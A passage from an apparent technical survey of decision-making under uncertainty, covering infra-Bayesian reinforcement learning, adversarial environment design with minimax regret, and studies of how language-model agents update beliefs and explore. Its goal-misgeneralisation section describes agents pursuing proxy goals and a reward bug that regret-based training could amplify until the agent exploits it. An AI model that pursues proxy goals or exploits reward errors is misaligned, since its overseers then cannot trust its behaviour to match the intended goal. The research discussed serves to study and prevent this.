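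up to constants and logarithms. The previous bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is lower in the long run, but the long run can be very long. With rewards on the same scale, and constants and logarithms ignored, the new bound becomes the smaller one after $S^7A$ episodes. For ten situations and two actions that is 20 million.

The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a $\sqrt T$ rate. Every episode starts afresh, so the bound doesn't cover mistakes that have permanent effects.

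What counts as a round also matters. When the operator changes the server after every request for help and each job is a round, a true model must allow for a loss of 10 from running a job. The lowest loss the agent can guarantee is then 5, so an agent that keeps asking for help forever satisfies the bound. If a block of jobs is treated as one round, much as Arora and colleagues do, the agent can learn to run the jobs instead.

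### The first implementation

In a May 2026 workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no situations that carry over from one step to the next. Because the update is linear, it creates no new corners, so the agent needs to store only the corners of its set. As a check, they gave the agent a single evaluator in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

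In the main bandit test, each arm pays 1 or 0. Before every round, an unknown and possibly hostile process may reset each arm's probability of paying 1, within the range 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payment of at least 0.4. The comparison agents are Bayesians who are each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and some of them pull arm 1. The regret of those that do can reach 0.5 a round, when the probability is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 a round.

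The new agent outperforms in this sense, but the result depends on which rivals it is compared with. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull arm 2. The agent maximises worst-case reward rather than minimising worst-case regret. A minimax regret rule would pull arm 1 with probability 0.375, which lowers the maximum regret to about 0.19 if the opponent can't see the draw.

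The agent also learns nothing in this test. If arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4 for 10,000 rounds, it pulls arm 2 every time and forgoes 3,000 in reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since a hostile process could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its odds. But the EXP3 algorithm, which they did not test, has an expected regret of at most about 167 relative to always pulling either arm, even if an opponent sets the odds. It would exploit arm 1 and still average at least 0.38 in the worst case. An infra-Bayesian agent with narrower hypotheses, such as "arm 1 yields at least 0.6", could also learn to exploit the arm, and low regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense would require this.

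For Newcomb's problem, the team used the payoffs above and a predictor that is right with probability $\alpha$. Taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking one is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose the better option both above and below that threshold. An agent that treats the contents of the box as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends, would take both boxes even at $\alpha=0.9$, and earn 2 on average instead of 9. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. An ordinary maximiser of expected reward that compared whole policies in the same model would make the same choices.

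A third experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. (The reported regrets fit a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 rounds.) The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 70% arm, but assigns no probability to the world being risky.

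| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds it gives up nearly everything it could have gained, because always pulling the worse arm loses 40. If an agent had to choose one arm for the whole run and knew which had the higher reward, caution would be worthwhile only if more than 4% of worlds were risky. Estimating how many worlds are risky is the kind of judgement one makes in choosing a prior.

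### Choosing the sets

Infra-Bayesianism arguably moves the problem of choosing a prior to the choice of sets. If the coin agent's only hypothesis were "heads has a probability between 0.55 and 0.7", it would overpay for bets on heads, just as the Bayesian overpaid for bets on tails. The hypothesis that heads could have any probability would be true, but an agent with only that hypothesis would never pay anything for either bet.

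The reply is that a true set is much easier to supply than a true distribution, and can be useful even if it leaves a lot out. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives an example. An agent observes a sequence of bits that are bad for it at square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and good elsewhere. If none of the agent's ordinary hypotheses makes this sequence likely, its learning algorithm can have low regret under all of them and still make the agent act foolishly whenever the sequence appears.

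We can now add the incomplete hypothesis "positions divisible by 4 or 9 are good, and anything may happen elsewhere". This permits bad bits at two-thirds of positions, while the square-free sequence has them at about 61%. An opponent bound by the hypothesis would give up the few extra bad bits to trigger the flaw. An algorithm with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have the flaw, even though the hypothesis doesn't describe the sequence exactly.

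Matolcsi still doubts that a short list of such hypotheses is enough. The guarantee weakens when good things happen that no hypothesis on the list explains. He imagines an agent that has learned a hot stove burns. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, so it is now better off overall than the worst case under every hypothesis it holds. It could touch the stove and still have low regret, since regret compares it only with that worst case. To rule this out, he thinks the agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses, which is close to what infra-Bayesianism was supposed to make unnecessary.

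A commenter argues that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible hypothesis under which touching it helps. The commenter also expects that a rich but manageable class exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across many domains. This gives some reason for hope but doesn't identify the class. In the 2026 experiments, the designers wrote the sets by hand for problems with two arms or two boxes.

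## 2020–2026: Training agents on the environments where they do worst

In those experiments the designers had to think of every environment themselves. When an agent trains in a simulator, a program can find some of the environments by searching for ones where the agent does badly. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed a general framework for this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The designer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each setting of the parameters is a *level*, which corresponds to a state in Wald's theory. An *adversary*, often another learning program, picks levels, and a policy trains on them by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that led to high rewards more likely.

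How the adversary picks levels determines which criterion the training approximates. If it picks them at random, the policy learns to maximise average reward, with all levels weighted equally. If it picks the levels with the lowest reward, the policy learns to do well in the worst case, which is minimax with rewards in place of losses. If it picks the levels with the highest regret, the training aims at minimax regret.

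### Why the adversary should not minimise reward

The easiest way to keep an agent's reward low in a maze is to wall off the goal, but then no policy can earn any reward and the agent has nothing to learn. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by walling off the goal, because even the best possible policy would earn no reward and the regret would be zero.

Dennis and colleagues give a small example with two policies and two levels:

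| Policy | Reward on level 1 | Reward on level 2 | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A has the higher worst-case reward, but choosing A gives up 100 on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other, so the minimax regret rule selects B.

Random sampling can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose there are five levels, and a cautious policy earns 75 on each. Five other policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with each policy failing on a different level. These policies average 80, so training on random levels would favor any of them over the cautious policy. But each has a regret of 100 on the level where it fails, compared with the cautious policy's regret of 25 on every level.

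In general, suppose every reward is clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the two classes is larger than the differences within either. Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap. A minimax regret policy therefore succeeds on every solvable level. The argument assumes that the agent does not randomise. In the example, choosing at random among the five risky policies earns 80 on average on every level and lowers the highest regret to 20, but the agent then fails one time in five.

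### Training with a rival agent

To calculate regret on a level, the adversary needs to know the best possible return there (the total reward, usually discounted), and nobody knows this for a complicated maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a *protagonist*, which is the agent the designer wants, and an *antagonist*, which works with the adversary:

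1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The protagonist learns to lower this number, and the antagonist and the adversary learn to raise it.

On an unsolvable level both agents earn nothing, so the adversary does too. It earns the most from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Among these, easier levels earn it more, because the agents are rewarded for finishing quickly. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in $M$ steps earns $1-0.9M/250$, so if the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.96 on a level the antagonist solves in 10 steps and 0.64 on one it solves in 100. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the easier level, the adversary has to build a harder one.

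Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if no player can gain by changing its own behaviour, and the adversary and antagonist can't gain by changing theirs together. The second condition is necessary. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both stand still and the adversary builds only unsolvable mazes. The antagonist can't earn any reward by moving, and the adversary can't gain by building a solvable maze because neither agent would try to solve it. No player can gain by changing alone, even though the protagonist hasn't learned to solve any mazes.

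Training can get stuck in a similar way in practice. When the adversary went through the maze square by square, deciding what to put on each, the agents learned to solve only mazes with paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when it chose where to put each object. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary in the square-by-square version built too many impossible mazes for either agent to start learning.

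They tested the trained policies on mazes that people had designed, with 50 trials for each figure:

| How the adversary picked training levels | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Lowest reward | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED did best, but it still failed more than half the time. In a second test, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the reward-minimising adversary could push as hard as the robot, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

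### Keeping and editing difficult levels

An adversary can also search for difficult levels without learning to build them. *Robust prioritised level replay*, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues published in 2021, keeps a store of levels. Some of the time it draws new levels at random, has the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret on each. New levels replace stored ones that have lower estimated regret. The rest of the time it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates.

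This method can only replay levels that the random generator has produced. If only one random level in a million has some important feature, the store may never contain such a level. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used for training, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point. It keeps the edited versions that have high regret, so it can turn one useful level into many similar ones.

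### Estimating regret without the best policy

Both methods depend on an estimate of regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two common ones. *Positive value loss* measures how far the agent's returns exceed its own predictions. It is biased because those predictions depend on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. *MaxMC* instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

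Estimating regret from the highest return so far can give a value that is too high or too low. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, and its place changes at random each time the agent plays. The best policy succeeds half the time. An agent that follows it has no regret, but its highest return is 1 and its average is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.5. If the agent has never solved a level that is solvable, its highest return there is 0, so the estimate is 0 even though the true regret is large. The adversary would keep choosing the first level and discard the second.

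*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar problems with the other estimates. According to the paper, the antagonist in PAIRED can be left with nothing to learn from, so PAIRED estimates regret poorly. FARR, a method from 2022, estimates regret more directly by training a separate policy for each level whose regret it needs, but this takes a lot of computation when each policy is slow to train.

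*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks levels by *learnability* instead of estimated regret. A level is learnable if the agent sometimes solves it but has not mastered it. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, one suitable score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero if the agent always or never succeeds. This excludes unsolvable levels without estimating the best return, but it also excludes solvable levels on which the agent always fails.

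Giving up regret also means giving up its guarantee. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that if the policy and adversary have reached equilibrium and the rewards satisfy conditions like those above, the policy can solve every solvable level. This guarantee applies to true regret, so it may not hold at an equilibrium reached by an adversary that maximises a poor estimate of regret.

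### The adversary's levels as a prior

At equilibrium, the adversary picks levels with fixed probabilities. These probabilities are a least favourable prior for regret, and the agent's policy is a Bayes rule for that prior. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) study this prior directly in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. In their problem, the agent doesn't know which Markov decision process it faces, and its policy may depend on everything it has observed, so the agent can learn as it acts.

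They also reject reward as the adversary's objective, because an adversary free to choose any prior could choose one under which all rewards are zero, and the agent would learn nothing about how to act. They then distinguish *Bayesian regret*, which compares the agent with someone who knows the true environment, from *Bayes-optimal regret*, which compares it with someone who knows only the prior. In the server job, with even odds of a change, asking only on an alarm has a Bayesian regret of 0.8, the average of its regrets of 0.6 and 1 in the two states. Its Bayes-optimal regret is zero because no other rule does better on average under that prior.

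The minimax theorem holds for Bayesian regret when there are finitely many environments, situations and actions, the rewards are known and the task has a fixed length. It generally fails for Bayes-optimal regret. An agent that knows Nature's prior before choosing a policy can use the Bayes rule and have no regret, but if the agent commits first, Nature can pick an environment where that policy is not optimal. The value of the game depends on who moves first whenever two of the environments have no optimal policy in common.

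Kleine Buening and colleagues find that the worst-case prior varies from problem to problem, so no standard prior can replace it. The policies they computed for worst-case priors, some of them only approximate, were more robust than policies for a uniform prior.

### Levels that drop out of training

A least favourable prior can assign zero probability to most levels. As in Wald's finite problems, a Bayes rule for such a prior may be dominated. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can therefore stop improving on the levels the adversary leaves out.

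Their example mixes ordinary mazes with two T-shaped ones. In a T-maze the goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the agent can't see which. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of 1 in both T-mazes. In the ordinary mazes the agent gets at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret is never above 0.9.

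An adversary that maximises regret therefore shows the agent only T-mazes, each half the time, even after the agent has nothing more to learn from them. A policy that chooses at random in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze is a minimax regret policy. A policy that behaves the same way in the T-mazes but solves the ordinary ones dominates it. Beukman and colleagues call the problem *regret stagnation*.

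It can also happen in the server job, where the lowest possible worst-case regret is about 0.88. Suppose the agent must also learn a routine task in which the worst mistake produces a regret of 0.5. The adversary never picks that task, and an agent that makes the mistake every time still has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

Beukman and colleagues' repair applies minimax regret repeatedly:

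1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels, and find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret on the rest, subject to the behaviour already fixed.
4. Repeat until no levels are left.

The policy's regret on the removed levels can't change, because its behaviour there is fixed. Its highest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because it could always keep its earlier behaviour. In the maze example, the second round removes the T-mazes and the agent learns to solve the ordinary mazes.

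The repair doesn't eliminate every dominated policy. Suppose two actions are equally good in the T-mazes, but one is worse on a third level that looks identical to the mazes. The agent may learn the worse action in the first round, and later rounds can't change it. Beukman and colleagues suggest that future work might break ties by the second-worst level, then the third-worst, and so on, whether or not the agent can tell the levels apart.

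They tested ReMiDi, an algorithm based on the repair, on problems designed to cause stagnation. In one, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The agent can see which lever is correct on some levels, but on others this is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while pulling the wrong lever on a visible level has a regret of only 2. Robust replay with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and its agent failed even on visible ones. ReMiDi's agent pulled the correct lever on every visible level and did as well as the other agent on hidden levels.

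Another test mixed ordinary walking with levels on which the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. These are the average returns for walking without disturbances:

| Training | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay by lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could often do well on every level and partly because errors in estimating regret can keep other levels in training. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires working out which histories could have occurred on earlier levels. The researchers could do this exactly in their tests, but it may be impractical in a more complicated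 simulator.

### When a policy learns the wrong goal

An agent can do well in training for the wrong reason. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner. When someone moves the cheese, the mouse still navigates the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner. Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah and their colleagues introduced the term *goal misgeneralisation* for this in two papers in 2022. The agent remains capable but acts as if it had a different goal, called a *proxy goal*.

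In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked which training objectives allow this. They distinguish two kinds of level. On an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On the other kind, which we call a *telling level*, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a fixed amount $C$. A maze with cheese in the corner is an ordinary level, while one with cheese elsewhere is usually a telling level.

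Every level is either ordinary or telling, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of telling levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment. Training is never perfect, so suppose it finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and its true return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best.

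To prove it, we construct the policy. On each telling level, let it follow a policy that is best for the proxy goal and falls short by more than $C$. On each ordinary level, let it follow any policy that is best for the proxy goal, which is then also best for the true one. In training, the policy loses return only on telling levels, and at most 1 on each, so

$$\text{average shortfall in training}\ \le\ \alpha\times1+(1-\alpha)\times0\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

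In use, the policy falls short by more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, so its average shortfall is more than $\beta C$. The theorem shows that such a policy can meet the training standard, but not how likely training is to find it.

Suppose the agent in the server example can check whether the server has changed, and people who change it nearly always leave a note. In training, someone changes the server without leaving a note once in every 1,000 jobs. An agent that runs the job unless there is a note loses 10 instead of 5 on that job, which adds only 0.005 to its average loss. If an intruder later changes the server before every job and leaves no notes, the agent loses an extra 5 each time.

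The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. It says that the policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any distribution of levels. Write $G(\pi,\theta)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $G(\pi,\Lambda)$ for its average over a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels. An average can't exceed the maximum, so

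$$G(\pi,\Lambda)\ \le\ \max_\theta G(\pi,\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_\theta G(\pi',\theta)+\varepsilon.$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see which level it is on. A single policy can then act optimally on every level, so the minimum on the right is zero and $G(\pi,\Lambda)\le\varepsilon$. Conversely, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. If the adversary finds only levels within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

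The comparison is uneven because the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter standard for the worst case than for the average. An average shortfall of 0.01 allows a policy to fail completely on one level in a hundred. Maximising the average would also work if training were precise enough. For example, if telling levels make up 0.1% of training and the average shortfall is at most 0.00001, the average shortfall on telling levels is at most 0.01. Training for minimax regret doesn't need this precision, because the adversary can find the telling levels and make them common.

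If the agent can't see which level it is on, the guarantee also weakens by the difference between the lowest possible worst-case regret and the lowest possible average regret in use. This difference can be 1 in Beukman and colleagues' mazes, because the T-mazes have an unavoidable regret of 1 and the ordinary mazes have none. The agent can't earn more than 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so the theorem then guarantees nothing about its performance there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a repair like Beukman and colleagues' could address this.

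Maximising the lowest return gives no protection either. If some mazes have no path to the cheese, the lowest return is zero for every policy, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does as well by this standard as any other. The policies that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained this way did badly on all kinds of level.

### Three maze tasks

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks in mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

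| Task | Most training levels | Telling levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

In the last task the mouse earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, it makes sense to collect all of them. When there are ten keys and three chests, a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting more than it needs. (The division into ordinary and telling levels is only approximate here.)

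The share of telling levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers trained some policies on random levels, some with robust replay and some with ACCEL, then tested them all on telling levels. To calculate regret, they used either the highest return recorded on a level or the exact best return, which they got by finding the best route through each maze. They included the exact return to see what a perfect estimate would achieve.

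When trained on random levels, the policies learned the proxy goal until telling levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. These policies did well on ordinary levels but still went for the corner, dish or keys on telling ones, so a general lack of skill did not cause their failures. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in a different game, so the threshold depends on the task.

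ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three tasks at every positive share tested. A run on either cheese task has 200 million training steps at 128 steps per level, or about 1.6 million levels. At the smallest share, 0.001%, random sampling would include about 16 telling levels in the whole run. ACCEL draws about as many from the random generator, but it can keep them and fill its store with edited copies.

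In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when telling levels made up 1% of training, and some succeeded with fewer. But each method except ACCEL with exact regret failed when the share was positive but too small. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some of the regret-trained policies also failed to reach it in certain positions.

When ACCEL used estimated regret, it did worse than random sampling on keys and chests. To get a high return on a telling level, the mouse must find the few chests quickly, which it seldom does by chance. The highest recorded return is therefore well below the best possible one, so the telling levels seem to have little regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's editing then worsened the problem by producing more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. Their results are good evidence that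 finding high-regret levels can prevent goal misgeneralisation, but weaker evidence that current methods can find them.

The regret-based methods also used more computing. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones played extra levels to estimate regret, so a run on a cheese task took about 80 minutes instead of 40. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since much longer training on random levels helped only slightly in the dish task.

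Learnability may not be a safe substitute for regret here, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there would never reach cheese that is off its route. Its success rate $p$ on those levels would be zero, so a score like $p(1-p)$ would also be zero, the same as for an unsolvable level, even though training on those levels would correct the mistake.

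### What the adversary must be able to reach

The theorem and the experiments assume that the agent can train on telling levels once the adversary finds them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one, so it had nothing to amplify when the original training distribution contained no telling levels. In a further test, the edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, and ACCEL succeeded even without telling levels in that distribution. The simulator therefore has to be able to produce the cases the agent must learn to recognise, such as a server that someone has changed without leaving a note, even if its usual settings never do.

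They also assume that the reward is correct on telling levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases, and a regret-maximising adversary could make such an error worse. Suppose a bug gives the mouse a large reward for hitting a wall in one unusual maze. A mouse that goes to the cheese in that maze has high measured regret, so the adversary will keep choosing the maze until the mouse learns to hit the wall. With random sampling, the mouse might never encounter the bug.

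## 2024–2026: Language-model agents in use

A designer who trains a policy in a simulator can choose the training criterion, but agents built on language models rarely offer that choice. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and complete tasks. An agent combines the model with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Usually nobody gives such an agent an explicit prior, set of priors or loss function, so we have to infer its decision rule from its behaviour.

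### How closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely an agent's choices follow Savage's standard, which is to pick the option with the highest expected utility under a personal probability. The method doesn't need an answer key. This helps with decisions such as sorting insurance claims, where experts disagree and a bad decision can turn out well by luck. The method assumes that an agent picks option $i$, with expected utility $\eta_i$, with probability

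$$\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the agent chooses at random. As $\alpha$ grows, it picks the best option more reliably.

Suppose that after an alarm the server agent puts the probability of a change at 0.5. The expected loss is then 5 for running and 4 for asking, or utilities of 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where a loss of 10 is 0 and no loss is 1. With $\alpha=10$ the agent asks 73% of the time, and with $\alpha=50$ it asks 99% of the time. But an agent with $\alpha=20$ that put the probability of a change at 0.44 would also ask 73% of the time, so the asking rate in this one choice isn't enough to determine both the agent's sensitivity $\alpha$ and its belief. With many different choices, Helzner's simulations recovered $\alpha$ well but determined beliefs and utilities only loosely.

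To illustrate the method, Helzner applied it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on insurance claims and on bets like Ellsberg's. The experiments varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Temperature detectably affected $\alpha$ in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method supports comparisons like this one within a single experimental design, but it can't rank models by how rational they are. It also assumes a single prior, so an agent that consistently judged bets by the worst prior in a set could look like a careless Bayesian.

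### Beliefs that move too far

Other researchers have tested beliefs directly. A Bayesian can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If the server agent starts with a probability of change of 0.2, an alarm raises it to 0.5 and silence lowers it to 0.059. Alarms have a probability of 0.32, so the average after the observation is

$$0.32\times0.5+0.68\times0.059=0.2,$$

the same as before. Now take an agent that ignores its prior and goes by the alarm alone. It moves to 0.8 after an alarm and stays at 0.2 after silence, for an average of 0.39. It could have known in advance that its probability would rise on average, which means it isn't updating by Bayes' theorem.

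Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Falck and colleagues that language models' predictions from examples in a prompt often violate this property. It also cites later work which found that some prompts and inference procedures reduce the violations.

The direction of the error varies. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings. When models reasoned step by step about forecasts or academic papers without new data, their beliefs drifted back towards their starting point. When they drew inferences from cards, with no useful background knowledge, they overreacted to weak evidence. Laboratory research combines rich background knowledge with a few noisy results, so neither finding settles how models behave there.

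Akke and colleagues had five language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) choose experiments. In one task, a model looked for the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. It chose ten batches of experiments, normally with all earlier results in its prompt. The results came from seven existing datasets. For comparison, the researchers ran statistical methods that estimate how good each untested option is and how uncertain that estimate is.

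No version of the language-model agents clearly beat the average statistical method across the datasets, although the models beat the best statistical method on two of them. Chemical knowledge did not reliably help. Giving the models the full chemical description, instead of disguising the ingredients as cars, birds and trees, helped about as much as one extra batch of data, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6 batches.

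To measure beliefs, Akke and colleagues had a second model read each reasoning text and estimate how likely the first model thought it was that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. By this measure, the models overreacted to new data on every dataset the researchers could test, whether or not the models knew the chemistry. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones, though a large first move can be reasonable because the first results are often the most informative. The stronger evidence of overreaction is that high beliefs tended to fall again, since a Bayesian would have expected the fall and set those beliefs lower. Noise in the measurements can produce the same pattern, so the researchers corrected for it and checked that a simulated Bayesian then showed no overreaction.

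### Intending to explore

The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts. Yet without the statistical tool, stronger stated intentions to explore did not lead to more novel choices. The models stayed close to combinations they had already tested and avoided the options the data gave them the least information about.

Akke and colleagues report that the models did act on the exploratory ideas they wrote down, but that these ideas were close to the earlier results, so testing them revealed little. Telling the models to consider the whole search space and reduce uncertainty did not change any measure of exploration. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped somewhat. When the researchers also removed the table of past results from the prompt, so that the agent could learn from the data only through the tool, it chose uncertain options about as often as a standard randomised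 method does.

The researchers had also switched off a filter through which the agent could impose its own preferences, which may directly account for part of that last effect. The extra exploration did not clearly improve the scores, either. Still, the results suggest that people who audit an agent by reading its reasoning can misjudge how much it will learn by following its stated strategy, even when its account of that strategy is sincere.

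### A puzzle that changes during play

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested agents in a grid game that changes as they play, whereas the biochemical datasets stayed fixed while the models worked. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees a five-by-five window, in which up to 20% of squares may appear incorrectly. Hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50. After 100 steps, the agent's actions become less reliable or use more energy. Some squares produce a key, a hazard or nothing, by rules the agent must discover. The agent can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares.

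The prompt warned the models that observations might be wrong and that the environment could shift. These are their success rates over 50 games at each size:

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the differences between the top four models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that moderate noise sometimes helped, but those tests used five games per setting, so one game changes the success rate by 20 points.

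The four stronger models gathered information mainly in the first few steps and seldom looked again. The map goes out of date, so a Bayesian would look again whenever they expected to gain more than they gave up by looking. Looking only at the start would make sense if the map never changed. We can't tell how much the models lost by looking so rarely, because the study doesn't calculate what the best policy could achieve. Luck also matters, because the standard set-up places only two key fragments on the grid and the agent has to get the third from a hidden square or a square with unknown rules.

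The studies therefore don't show that language models follow any one of the classical criteria. In the biochemical tasks, the models updated too strongly and explored too little to count as good Bayesians, and nobody has shown that they guard against a worst case instead. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer who wants an agent to follow a particular rule has to build it in.

### A Bayesian controller

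Papamarkou and colleagues propose building Bayesian decision-making into the software that directs language models. They think making a model itself update by Bayes' theorem would take too much computation and be too difficult conceptually. The probabilities a model assigns to words are also a poor substitute for beliefs about the task. Each wording of an answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it, and a high probability for the next word does not mean the answer is likely to be right.

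The proposal leaves the models and tools as they are and adds a separate controller that keeps probabilities for the few facts that matter to the decision. In one example, several models write and check a piece of code, and the controller tracks the probability that the code will pass all its tests. The controller treats each message from a model or tool as an observation and updates its probabilities. It then acts, unless the expected improvement from another call is worth more than the call's cost.

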